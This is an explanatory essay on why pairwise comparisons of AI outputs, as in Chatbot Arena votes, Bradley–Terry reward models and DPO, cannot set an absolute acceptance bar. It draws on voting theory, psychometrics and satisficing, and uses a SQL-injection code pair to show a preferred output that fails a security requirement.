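# Comparative and absolute judgments of AI outputs: why knowing which output is better does not tell you whether it is good enough

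## Two questions: which output is better, and is it good enough?

An AI system can produce many outputs for the same request. The request and its requirements make up a *task* (many papers say "prompt"), and the outputs a system produces for it are *candidates*. A *judge* is anyone or anything that evaluates them. A *comparative judgment* is a verdict on which of two or more candidates for a task is better. An *absolute judgment* is a verdict on whether one output meets a standard, regardless of what other outputs exist. That standard is the *acceptance bar*, which an output must reach before anyone uses it, merges it into a codebase, publishes it or pays for it.

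Voting theorists make the same distinction. A ballot can ask voters to rank the candidates or to mark the ones they approve of. Brams and Sanver (2006), in *Voting Systems That Combine Approval and Preference*, argued that rankings and approvals are different kinds of information and that neither can be derived from the other. They write a voter's opinion as "a b | c d", meaning that the voter ranks four candidates from left to right and approves of those to the left of the line. The same ranking is compatible with five positions of the line, from approving nobody to approving everybody. When Brams and Sanver (2009) republished the paper as a book chapter, they wrote more cautiously that the two "cannot necessarily" be derived from one another, which is right because a few inferences can be made.

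### The judges

Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare language models, combines both questions in a single vote. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side, and presses one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad.

Other judges are general-purpose language models that receive the task, one or more outputs, and written instructions for judging them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three common forms of instruction: rate one response from 1 to 10, say which of two responses is better, or rate a response against a reference answer. *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Daly and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM tool that offers both single ratings and pairwise comparison. Its users preferred single ratings for structured tasks and pairwise comparison for more subjective ones.

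A *reward model* gives an output a numerical score, and often learns to do so from people's choices between pairs of outputs. A *verifier* checks whether an output is correct and accepts or rejects it. Some verifiers are language models, and others are programs that run tests.

Developers usually check an automated judge by how often it picks the better of two outputs, as *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) notes. Many then use the judge to decide which outputs to accept.

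### A bar at 0.80

Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, the bar for "good enough" is 0.80, and a system has produced two candidate outputs for each of two tasks.

| Task | Candidate | Quality | Place within its task | Meets the bar? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 0.95 | better | yes |
| A | A2 | 0.90 | worse | yes |
| B | B1 | 0.40 | better | no |
| B | B2 | 0.20 | worse | no |

A judge that ranks perfectly picks A1 and B1. Its *within-task accuracy*, which is how often it ranks the better of two candidates for the same task first, is 100%. But one of its two picks, B1, is unusable, even though it is better than B2. The judge also rejects A2, which is usable, because A1 is better. Better ranking cannot fix this, since the judge makes no ranking mistakes.

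The perfect ranker gets the *order within each task* right, placing A1 above A2 and B1 above B2. It need not get the *order across tasks* right, which here is A1, A2, B1, B2. For example, it could score the candidates for task A at 0.95 and 0.90 and those for task B at 1.40 and 1.20. Both tasks would still be in the right order, but the two bad outputs would be at the top of the combined list. The scores for task B contain a *task offset*, an amount (here 1.00) added equally to the scores of all candidates for one task.

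Even a full ranking of outputs across tasks does not show where the bar lies. The ranking A1, A2, B1, B2 is the same whether the bar is 0.97 and nothing passes, 0.80 and two outputs pass, or 0.30 and three pass. Conversely, if the bar is 0.80, pass/fail results alone show that A1 and A2 pass but give no reason to choose one over the other.

Real judges show the same separation. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. They describe a voter who perceives two answers as having qualities $q_a$ and $q_b$ and who holds a threshold $r$. The voter presses "both are bad" when the better answer falls short, that is, when

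$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r,$$

and otherwise prefers the answer of higher quality. From January to August 2024 the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pairs rose by 1.91 percentage points a month. Among votes that did pick a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend at all. Controls for the prompts, for the way companies served the models and for changes to the website left the rise in place, so Chen and colleagues attribute it to the voters. Either the voters' threshold rose or they noticed more flaws in the same answers; the vote cannot tell these apart. In both cases the models became less acceptable while keeping their order.

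AI judges can be equally good at ranking outputs but differ in how accurately they score them. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), a study of AI judges that rate work from various occupations, two judges put pairs in the right order almost equally often (0.595 and 0.596 of the time), but their average errors on the rating scale differed by 4.4 points. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* found a similar difference between languages within a single reward model. On safety examples, the model ordered pairs correctly at similar rates in English (93%) and Ukrainian (87%), but under one fixed cut-off it accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

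### Errors at the bar

A judge choosing the better of two candidates can make one kind of mistake, choosing the worse one. A judge that applies a bar can make two kinds. *False acceptance* means passing an output that does not meet the bar, such as B1. *False rejection* means failing an output that does meet it, such as A2. A single error rate does not distinguish between the two, as *Verification Mirage* (2026) points out in a study of models that check answers to questions about medical images.

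One of the two errors can be far more common than the other. *KernelAudit* (2026) examined verifiers for AI-written GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. Its main pool held 268 kernels that failed the study's requirements and 96 that met them. Each verifier accepted between 120 and 233 of the failing kernels and rejected at most 12 of the sound ones. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tested verifiers that language models had written for AI agents' tasks, found the reverse problem. Some of these verifiers rejected every test case for their task, good or bad, which made them useless even though they never made a false acceptance. In the study's archived records, these verifiers accounted for 88% to 96% of each model's false rejections.

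A judge's acceptance is also less reliable when fewer of the incoming outputs are acceptable. Suppose a judge passes 90% of acceptable outputs and 20% of unacceptable ones. If half of the incoming outputs are acceptable, about 82% of those it passes are acceptable (45 out of every 55). If only a tenth are, the figure drops to a third (9 out of every 27). The share of passed outputs that are acceptable is the judge's *precision*. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) shows that if a system keeps generating answers until a verifier accepts one, with unlimited attempts, the expected correctness of the final answer approaches the verifier's precision.

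Many judges return a probability instead of a yes or no. Such a judge is *calibrated* if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that about 90% of the outputs it scores at 0.9 are acceptable. Halving all of a calibrated judge's probabilities keeps the outputs in the same order but makes the probabilities wrong. Conversely, a judge that answers 0.6 for every output in a pool where 60% are acceptable is calibrated but cannot rank the outputs. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German law, notes that a judge that is stricter than human graders by a constant amount can still correlate highly with their grades, so the study measures agreement on pass or fail separately.

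### What carries over from one question to the other

If two outputs are compared on the same quality scale as the bar, knowing whether one meets the bar sometimes tells you whether the other does. If the worse one meets it, so does the better one, and if the better one fails, so does the worse one. Brams and Sanver build this into their definitions by requiring a voter who approves of one candidate and disapproves of another to rank the approved one higher. But if the better output passes, as A1 does, the worse one may pass or fail. If the worse output fails, as B2 does, the better one may also pass or fail.

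A reliable ranking can reduce the number of absolute judgments needed, but it cannot replace them. With seven ranked candidates, the cutoff for "good enough" can fall in eight places. Checking the middle candidate rules out half of them, and repeating this with the remaining candidates settles all seven verdicts in three checks. If the top candidate fails, that one check rules out the whole set.

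Market research shows why the proviso about the scale matters. Researchers often use a "dual response" format, in which people first pick their favourite among several products and then say whether they would buy it. Brazell, Diener and colleagues (2006), in *The no-choice option and dual response choice designs*, presented the format as a remedy for a weakness of surveys with a "none of these" option, because a person who picks "none" reveals nothing about which product is more attractive. Hung, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Response in Conjoint Analysis*, found that people apply a budget limit when they answer the buying question but ignore it when they pick a favourite. A shopper may therefore prefer the more expensive of two cameras but be willing to buy only the cheaper one. The less preferred camera passes and the preferred one fails, because the bar includes a budget limit that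 the comparison left out. The same can happen with AI outputs when the bar includes requirements, such as cost or legal clearance, that nobody mentioned to the judge who compared the outputs.

### The format of a question does not settle the kind of judgment

It is tempting to equate absolute judgment with showing the judge one output, and comparative judgment with showing it two. Neither match holds.

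A score for a single output may only show how it ranks against others. In one of its judge instructions, *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) has the judge decide whether a response "meets an acceptable standard" and then give it a number from 1 to 10. The instruction sets no pass mark, so a 7 could mean either acceptance or rejection. The problem is worse for reward models that learn only from choices between candidates for the same task. They score outputs one at a time, but nothing in their training determines how high the scores for a task should be overall.

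A comparison can give an absolute verdict if one side of it is an *anchor*, a fixed point that ties comparisons to a standard. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a judge instruction to compare a model's answer with a high-quality reference answer. If the reference meets the bar, any answer that beats it does too. An answer that loses may still be good enough. Candidate A2, for example, loses to a reference of quality 0.95 but is acceptable at a bar of 0.80. Wins and losses both settle whether an answer is good enough only when the reference is exactly at the bar.

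The option to reject everything is another anchor, and it differs from a tie. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), the judge may answer "no preference" because two solutions might be equally correct or equally incorrect. That answer spares the judge a forced guess, but it lumps together two perfect solutions and two useless ones. The "both are bad" button separates them. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, used those votes to give comparison scores a fixed zero. They imagine a fictitious "bad" model with a score of zero and set the probability of a "both bad" vote on models with scores $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ to

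$$P(\text{both bad}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta_A} + e^{\beta_B}}.$$

Two models that both score 2 get this vote about 6% of the time, and two that both score −2 get it about 79% of the time. An ordinary comparison model uses only the difference between the scores, which is zero in both cases, so it predicts that the two are equally likely to win.

### Four decisions

People use judges to make four kinds of decision about outputs, and each calls for different knowledge.

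| Decision | What it settles | Knowledge it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Select | which candidate to keep for one task | order within the task |
| Accept | whether to use a given output | where the bar lies |
| Filter | which outputs to keep from a pool that spans many tasks | order across tasks, and the bar unless the number to keep is fixed |
| Route | which model or person handles a task | expected order of models on the task; the bar, if the question is whether any model will do |

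The usual selection method is *best-of-n*, which generates n candidates and keeps the one that the judge ranks highest. A judge can do this badly even if its scores agree reasonably well with reference scores overall. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a judge on 5,000 tasks with four candidates each. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all tasks but at only 0.27 within tasks. Much of the overall agreement came from recognising which tasks had good answers in general, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same task. The judge's picks achieved 21% of the improvement over random selection that perfect picks would have achieved.

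An output often has to be accepted or rejected with no other candidate to compare it with. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes a judge that gates each step of a running system, so it has to assess a single output each time. The level of the score then matters as much as how it ranks outputs. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four language models grade 224 real exam answers by high-school students. The models' marks differed from the expert's by two points or more on 26% to 49% of the answers. A second human grader, who marked 50 of the answers, never differed from the expert by that much.

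Filtering compares outputs from different tasks, so task offsets that are harmless in selection can affect the result. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that adding a constant to all the scores for one task doesn't change any best-of-n choice but can change what a filter keeps. Keeping the best 30% of a pool requires only a ranking across tasks, while keeping every acceptable output also requires a cut-off at the minimum acceptable quality. A cut-off from one dataset may not mark the same quality in another. For five of the six reward models they tested, a score that kept 30% of the responses in one dataset kept 46% to 60% in a related one. The second dataset may contain better responses, but the cut-off alone cannot show this.

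Routing can happen before any output exists. Frick and colleagues used only comparative votes to build a router that predicts which models would win on a given task and chooses among them within a cost limit. Comparative votes are enough there because some model will answer in any case. A router that can also hand the task to a person has to predict whether the best available model's output would be good enough. If people can take only a fixed number of tasks, though, the router only needs to rank the tasks by how poorly the models are likely to do on them.

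## What pairwise comparisons leave undetermined

Most reward models, and many public rankings of language models, get their scores from a statistical model of people's choices between pairs of outputs. These comparisons determine the differences between scores but not their absolute level, so they are not enough to set a cut-off above which every output is acceptable.

### From comparisons to scores

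The method began in psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone (1927) wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. He supposed that the excellence a person perceives in a specimen varies around a typical value from one look to the next, and that the person prefers whichever specimen seems better at that moment. Two specimens with similar typical values will then each win about half the time, while one with a much higher value will nearly always win. The share of wins therefore gives only the distance between the two specimens on a scale. Thurstone noted that "the origin of the psychological scale is arbitrary" and suggested choosing one specimen to serve as zero.

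Reward models mostly use a close relative, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. According to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already described it in 1928, for rating chess players. In the *Bradley–Terry model*, each output $y$ for a task $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and the probability that one output beats another depends on the difference between their scores:

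$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal scores give a win rate of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Thurstone's version replaces $\sigma$ with the cumulative normal curve, and the two models usually fit data about equally well.

This formula makes odds multiply, which is one reason to choose it. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A beats C at 6 to 1. Hamilton and colleagues show that this rule alone is enough to derive the model.

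Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, illustrates the model with a taste test in which people made 372 comparisons among four versions of a product. He writes each score $r$ as a positive "worth", $e^{r}$, so that a version's chance of winning is its share of the pair's combined worth. The fitted worths are 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14, which makes the second version clearly the favourite. Multiplying all four worths by the same number would change no prediction, so Bradley settles on one set by requiring them to add up to 1. The worths would be the same whether all four versions were delicious or all were barely edible, provided that tasters chose between them in the same proportions.

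### Why the training loss ignores the level

To train a reward model, developers collect tasks with a preferred output $y^+$ and a rejected output $y^-$, then look for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$ over all the pairs. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Reversing the sign and averaging over the $N$ pairs gives the *training loss*, the quantity that training tries to make small:

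$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

A pair in the right order with a gap of 1 adds 0.31 to the sum, and the same pair in the wrong order adds 1.31.

Now add a task offset $c(x)$ to every score for task $x$, so that $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$. In any comparison within the task, the offset cancels:

$$r'(x,y^+) - r'(x,y^-) = r(x,y^+) + c(x) - r(x,y^-) - c(x) = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-).$$

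Adding an offset $c$ to the reward of every candidate for a task changes neither the predicted win rates nor the loss. Because $c$ can be any function of the task, the offset can be any size and can differ between tasks. Zhao (2026) proves the same result in *From Approximation to Emergence* and concludes that a reward model's zero level is arbitrary for each task. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski add that the offset can also depend on anything else the candidates for a task share, such as style.

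Training also does not push the scores towards the right level, because each pair raises the preferred output's score and lowers the rejected output's score by the same amount. If every output had its own freely adjustable score, the average score for a task would stay where it started.

Ratings, unlike pairwise comparisons, provide evidence about the level of a task's scores. If people rate each output and the loss is the squared difference between score and rating, shifting a task's scores away from its ratings raises the loss, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out. A model trained this way can still get the level wrong.

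Developers can live with an arbitrary level because their main use for reward models does not depend on it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they adjust a language model to produce higher-scoring outputs while keeping it close to a reference model. Zhao shows that the ideal result is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the reference model's probability of producing $y$, $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from it, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An offset multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the resulting language model is the same.

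A popular alternative, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. It relies on the same cancellation. Taking logarithms of the formula above and rearranging gives

$$\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} = \log Z(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

The term $\log Z(x)$ is the same for all candidates for a task, so it cancels in every comparison and DPO never has to estimate it. A quality score that uses only the difference between the other two terms therefore omits the absolute level of quality. For example, if all possible outputs are equally good on one task and equally bad on another, the formula leaves the reference model unchanged on both tasks, so the difference is zero for every output.

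### The same win rate with different verdicts

Suppose the bar is at a score of 0 and a task has two candidates. Here are three possibilities for their true scores.

| True scores | Gap | Win rate of the better output | Which outputs meet the bar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 1 | 73% | both |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 1 | 73% | only the better one |
| −1 and −2 | 1 | 73% | neither |

More comparisons between the two candidates will never distinguish these cases, because all three rows predict the same results at every sample size. Someone who began by thinking the three equally likely should still think so after a million comparisons. More comparisons only make the estimate of the gap more precise, reducing its standard error from about 0.23 after a hundred comparisons to about 0.002 after a million.

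A more decisive win does not show that the better output is good enough either. With scores of −1 and −6, the better output wins 99% of the time, but both outputs fail. Adding a third candidate does not help, because it adds another unknown score along with the new comparisons.

Psychologists who use comparisons instead of ratings have long faced the problem that a person may judge one item more positively than another without finding either attractive (Bockenholt, 2004, *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings*). For AI outputs, Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, warn that a system may choose the least bad of many unacceptable answers. They let annotators reject every candidate to establish where acceptability begins.

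### How many numbers are missing

Comparisons can link items that nobody compared directly. In Bradley's taste test, no one compared the third version with the fourth, but the model predicts that the third would win 62% of the time, because tasters had compared both with the first and second versions. Bradley calls a set of comparisons *connected* if the items cannot be divided into groups with no comparisons between them. If they can, the comparisons do not determine how high one group's scores are relative to another's.

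The usual training data for a reward model split in this way. Every comparison is between candidates for the same task, so each task forms its own group with its own free offset. With 1,000 tasks, a developer who wants to accept or reject outputs has to find 1,000 separate cut-offs that the comparisons don't provide.

Comparisons across tasks would reduce that number. Suppose the true scores are 2 and 1 for one task and −1 and −2 for another. If a judge could compare the better output from each task, the first would win 95% of the time. That win rate corresponds to a gap of 3, which the developer could use to put both tasks' scores on the same scale. In principle, 999 accurately measured gaps of this kind could place all 1,000 tasks on one scale.

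The developer would still not know where the bar lies on the shared scale. Adding 3 to every score turns the second task's −1 and −2 into 2 and 1, so two failing outputs now appear to pass, and no comparison within or across tasks can reveal the change. To locate the bar, someone must judge at least some outputs against it.

| What the judge gets right | Cut-offs still needed for 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|
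| Order within each task | 1,000 |
| Order of all outputs on a shared scale | 1 |

The second row assumes that the same point on the scale is good enough for every task. If medical advice has to meet a higher standard than a birthday poem, a single cut-off works only if the scale measures how far each output is above or below the standard for its own task. A scale of general quality would need a different cut-off for each kind of task.

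Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that developers should collect comparisons across tasks. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't require both outputs to answer the same request. Outputs for different tasks also tend to differ more in quality than outputs for the same task, and people judge large differences more reliably. Under some assumptions about how scores are distributed, Sun and colleagues prove that annotators would label cross-task pairs more accurately on average than same-task pairs. However, their argument assumes that people can place outputs for different tasks on a common scale, and it isn't obvious how an annotator should decide whether a birthday poem is better than a tax calculation.

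### What a network may learn anyway

A serious objection to the count of one missing number per task is that the proof lets the scores for each task move independently, but a neural network computes the scores for all tasks with the same parameters. It cannot easily raise one task's scores without affecting others. Training it on comparisons within tasks may therefore make its scores somewhat comparable across tasks.

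Sun and colleagues explain why reward models have to share parameters. On Chatbot Arena, people had made more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models, enough to estimate a separate score for each model. In reward-model training, each output typically appears in just one comparison, so the network has to predict scores from features of the task and output. It can then also score outputs that nobody has compared.

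Refusals show how this could produce useful information across tasks. Suppose people preferred an answer to a refusal on many training tasks, and the network learned to give refusals low scores. If all the candidates for a new task are refusals, they will all score low, which correctly suggests that none of them is any good, even though the training loss did not require this.

The same process can also produce misleading scores. If people usually preferred the longer of two answers, the network may give high scores to every candidate for a task that calls for a long essay, including the bad essays. Length may be a fair guide to which answer people prefer within a task, but differences in length between tasks mostly reflect what each task asked for.

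Other features get no direct training. A simple reward model might add one term that depends on the output to another that depends on the difficulty of the task. Difficulty is the same for both outputs in a pair, so its term cancels, and the comparisons provide no evidence about how large it should be. A real network mixes such features, so it is hard to predict how training will affect the overall level of its scores.

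Sun and colleagues also prove that, with enough data and under certain conditions, a network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss recovers the true scores up to an additive constant. The result is about differences between outputs paired as they are in the training data. If each training pair compares outputs for the same task, it guarantees only the differences within tasks, and a network that can recognise the task can still add a different offset to each task's scores. The result seems to support the objection only if the constant is taken to be the same for all tasks, in which case only one number would be missing.

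Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, looked for patterns in the levels of the scores that actual reward models give. They took 4,000 prompts covering chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding, and had each of five language models answer every prompt 32 times. Reward models scored the answers, and the researchers averaged each language model's scores on each prompt. They tried to predict these averages from the prompt alone, using a simple linear model fitted on half the prompts.

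For one of the reward models, the predictions explained 46% to 59% of the variation in the averages on the other half of the prompts, depending on which language model had written the answers. The averages could have been unpredictable, because each includes an arbitrary offset. Some of the explained variation came from differences between the four categories, but the predictions also explained 19% to 50% of the variation within a category.

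Hasanaliyev and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call speculation. Training sets contain many prompts with only a few responses each, which may push the network towards using a single scale for all prompts. And some responses, such as refusals, may get low scores whatever the prompt.

These results show that the levels follow a pattern, but not that the pattern reflects quality. If a reward model added 5 points to every answer about cooking, the offset would be easy to predict from the prompt but unrelated to how good the answers were. Hasanaliyev and colleagues also used their predictions to choose among language models, with good results. Those results don't show that the levels reflect quality either, because the test compares models on the same prompt, where any offset cancels.

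Developers therefore have to test whether a particular reward model's scores mean the same thing across tasks. Two networks can have the same loss and within-task accuracy while assigning very different levels to the same tasks. To tell them apart, developers need absolute judgments of outputs from many tasks, and they need to repeat the test after retraining the model or moving to new kinds of task. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran tests of this kind and found that the levels of several released reward models carry useful information.

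### When one score is not enough

Pairwise comparisons leave the overall level of the scores arbitrary, and the size of the gaps between scores depends on the judges as well as the outputs. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people repeatedly chose which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The true difference was known on every trial. Setting aside any bias towards one side, the least sensitive participant would choose correctly about 61% of the time when the difference was one step, and the most sensitive about 94%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to each person's choices would give a gap about six times as large for the most sensitive participant as for the least, for the same pair of bars. A close vote may therefore mean that two outputs are nearly equal, or that people failed to notice an important difference.

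Sometimes no set of scores fits. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, their preferences are *non-transitive*, and any scores would have to put A both above and below C. Transitive preferences can also fail to fit a particular model. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. A wins both of its match-ups, but the odds do not multiply as the Bradley–Terry model requires. If people compare each pair equally often, the fitted model ranks the items by total wins and puts B first, because B beats C so often.

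Xing found a small departure of this kind in Chatbot Arena votes on 32 language models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds between pairs was cyclic, meaning that no single set of scores could represent it. Sampling noise alone would have produced about 2.5% on average, and rarely 4.2% or more ($p = 0.008$). A single score per model still described the votes well. The votes came from many voters and prompts, and pooling them can create cycles even if each voter is consistent.

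Without a single score, there is no single scale on which to set a threshold, though people may still be able to judge each output against a standard. If answer A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, all three may be good enough to use, or none may be.

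## What an acceptance bar consists of

Comparisons alone cannot locate an acceptance bar, so someone has to set one. Bars commonly take four forms.

| Kind of bar | An output passes if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum on one scale | its quality reaches a set level | a translation must score at least 80 out of 100 |
| List of requirements | it meets every item | code must work, be secure and follow the project's style |
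| Parity with a reference | it is at least as good as a chosen piece of work | a market report must match one by a professional |
| Probability threshold | it is likely enough to be acceptable, given the cost of mistakes | an answer must be more than 90% likely to be correct |

A probability threshold sets how sure a judge must be that an output is acceptable before letting it through. It does not define what is acceptable, so it works alongside the other kinds of bar.

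### "Taller" and "tall"

Ordinary language separates comparisons from standards. "Kim is taller than Lee" can be true however tall they are, but "Kim is tall" depends on a standard of height (Kennedy, *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics*). Similarly, "an" is a longer word than "a", but neither is a long word (Klein, 1980, *A Semantics for Positive and Comparative Adjectives*).

Klein argued that the standard comes from a *comparison class*, the set of things the speakers have in mind. A person who sees two blocks may call the taller one tall, then call it short once someone adds several taller ones. Both answers are correct because the comparison class has changed. Similarly, a judge that sees a weak AI answer next to a terrible one may call the weak answer "good" and mean only that it is the better of the two.

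In Klein's account, Kim is taller than Lee if Kim counts as tall in some comparison class and Lee does not. By the same reasoning, "A is better than B" means that A would meet some bar that B would not, which may not be the bar actually in use. Kennedy notes that other linguists start from degrees of height and use them to define both "tall" and "taller". Their accounts still require a standard for "tall" but not for "taller".

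### A minimum on one scale

The simplest bar is a minimum level of quality. Simon (1955) used this idea in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* to describe how people choose when they lack the time or information to find the best option. They look for one that is good enough, a strategy he later called *satisficing*.

Simon gives the example of a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are then both satisfactory, even though any seller would prefer $25,000. But Simon notes that offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each one before seeing the next, with no other offer to compare it to.

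Simon also worked out how to set a rational minimum. The seller should accept today's offer if it exceeds the price they could expect by refusing it and choosing well afterwards. Suppose one offer arrives on each of three days, every price between $10,000 and $20,000 is equally likely, and the seller must take the last offer. That last offer will be worth $15,000 on average, so on the second day the seller should refuse anything lower. A seller who refuses the first offer and then follows this rule can expect $16,250, so that is the right minimum on the first day. The minimum for the same house therefore falls as the deadline approaches.

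An acceptance bar can depend on what happens after a rejection. A developer who can easily generate another candidate can set a higher minimum than one who has to deliver within the hour.

Real sellers rarely know the probabilities. Simon suggests that they start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in. He also suggests that people in general raise their standards when satisfactory options are easy to find and lower them when such options are hard to find. Rising standards are one possible explanation for the growing share of "both are bad" votes on Chatbot Arena.

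### A list of requirements

Some choices involve several qualities that have no common unit. Simon mentions comparing two jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of work and prestige. A person can set a minimum $k_i$ for each quality $V_i$ and call an option satisfactory only if

$$V_i \ge k_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

If a job must meet a separate minimum on each attribute, a high salary cannot make up for an unbearable climate. Many bars for AI outputs work the same way, so the preferred output can fail while the other passes. This cannot happen when preference and acceptance both depend on a single scale.

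Suppose the task is to write a Python function that finds a customer by email address. The code must keep the address separate from the database command, so that nobody can smuggle in commands of their own. Here is candidate A:

```python
def find_customer(db, email: str):
    """Return the customer with this email address, or None."""
    email = email.strip()
    if "@" not in email:
        return None
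    query = f"SELECT * FROM customers WHERE email = '{email}'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchone()
```

And here is candidate B:

```python
def find_customer(db, e):
    q = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE email = ?"
    return db.execute(q, (e,)).fetchone()
```

Candidate A has a clear description, removes stray spaces, skips the search when the input cannot be an email address, and works on ordinary addresses. But it pastes the input straight into the command. If someone enters `x@y' OR '1'='1`, the condition becomes true for every row, so the function returns a customer whose address they never knew. Candidate B is terse and has no description, but it treats the same input as an address and finds no matching customer. A judge comparing clarity and completeness would prefer A, even though only B meets the bar.

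With a list of requirements, people can also reach a clear verdict in cases where a comparison gives none. Klein supposes that being clever involves two abilities, handling numbers and handling people. If Sue is better with numbers, Dick is better with people, and nobody has agreed how to weigh the two, there is no definite answer to who is cleverer. But if a job requires a set minimum of each ability, both may clearly qualify.

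Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026) describes a coding benchmark that uses both a list of requirements and a quality score. A solution passes only if it meets every "blocker", a criterion that a project's maintainer would reject a solution for failing. Each solution also gets a weighted quality score, which is zero if the solution fails any blocker.

The average score and the pass rate, which is the share of solutions that clear the blockers, can rank models differently. Suppose failed solutions score 0. If 60% of one model's solutions pass and score 0.70 each, its average is 0.42. If 45% of another's pass and score 0.95 each, its average is slightly higher, at about 0.43. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* charts the average score but not the pass rate.

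### Whether careful comparison is enough

A careful judge who notices the security hole in candidate A will prefer B only if they give the hole enough weight. Suppose the judge awards up to 2 points for clarity, 2 for completeness and 1 for documentation, plus $W$ points for keeping the address separate.

| Candidate | Clarity | Completeness | Documentation | Address kept separate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
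| A | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | $W$ | $2 + W$ |

If $W$ is 2, A wins by 5 to 4. If $W$ is 4, B wins by 6 to 5, but a secure function that scored 0 on the other three qualities would still lose to A. A secure function always beats an insecure one only if $W$ is greater than 5, the highest total the other three qualities can reach.

The reply is right that a judge who weighs the requirement that heavily will pick an acceptable output whenever there is one. But to do so, the judge has to check each output against the requirement, which is an absolute judgment. Reporting only the winner discards the result of that check. If both candidates have the security hole, one still wins, and the hole has no effect on which one.

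Expert comparisons of professional work offer some support for the reply. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts from various occupations compared AI models' work with a professional's, spending more than an hour on each comparison on average and explaining their choices. The most common reason models lost was that they had not fully followed the instructions, so careful judges do penalise missed requirements. But the reasons given for losses do not show how many of the models' winning entries had also missed a requirement.

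### Parity with a reference

GDPval also uses parity with a reference as its bar. Its full set contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and each task takes a professional seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, experts saw the request and the finished work without being told who had made each piece. They judged 47.6% of the work by the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as the professional's or better. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, also judges AI work against a human's.

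Under this kind of bar, the standard for each task depends on how well one professional happened to do it. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest that stronger models could later replace the professionals as the reference. That would keep the win rate informative as models improve, but the same piece of work could pass one year and fail the next. They also consider a workflow in which an expert reviews a model's output, tries again if it is unsatisfactory, and does the job alone if the model keeps falling short. The expert then has to judge whether the output is satisfactory rather than whether it is as good as a colleague's.

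School exams show how comparisons can maintain a standard without creating it. Exam boards in England normally set grade boundaries so that the national spread of grades stays roughly stable, as Benton, Gill and colleagues (2022) explain in *A summary of OCR's pilots of the use of Comparative Judgement*. Critics say this can hide real improvement. The regulator's *Improving awarding* describes pilots run in 2018 and 2019 to find a way to use examiners' judgment to maintain standards.

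In its own trials, the exam board OCR asked examiners whether a script with, say, 63 marks deserved a higher grade than one from the previous year with 62, rather than whether it deserved a grade B. The examiners usually could not see the marks. Suppose last year's boundary for a B was 60. If this year's scripts with 57 marks win half their comparisons against last year's scripts with 60, then 57 represents the same standard and becomes the new boundary. The comparisons would have had the same results if last year's boundary had been 50. They match marks between the two exams, but the decision about what deserves a B has to be made separately.

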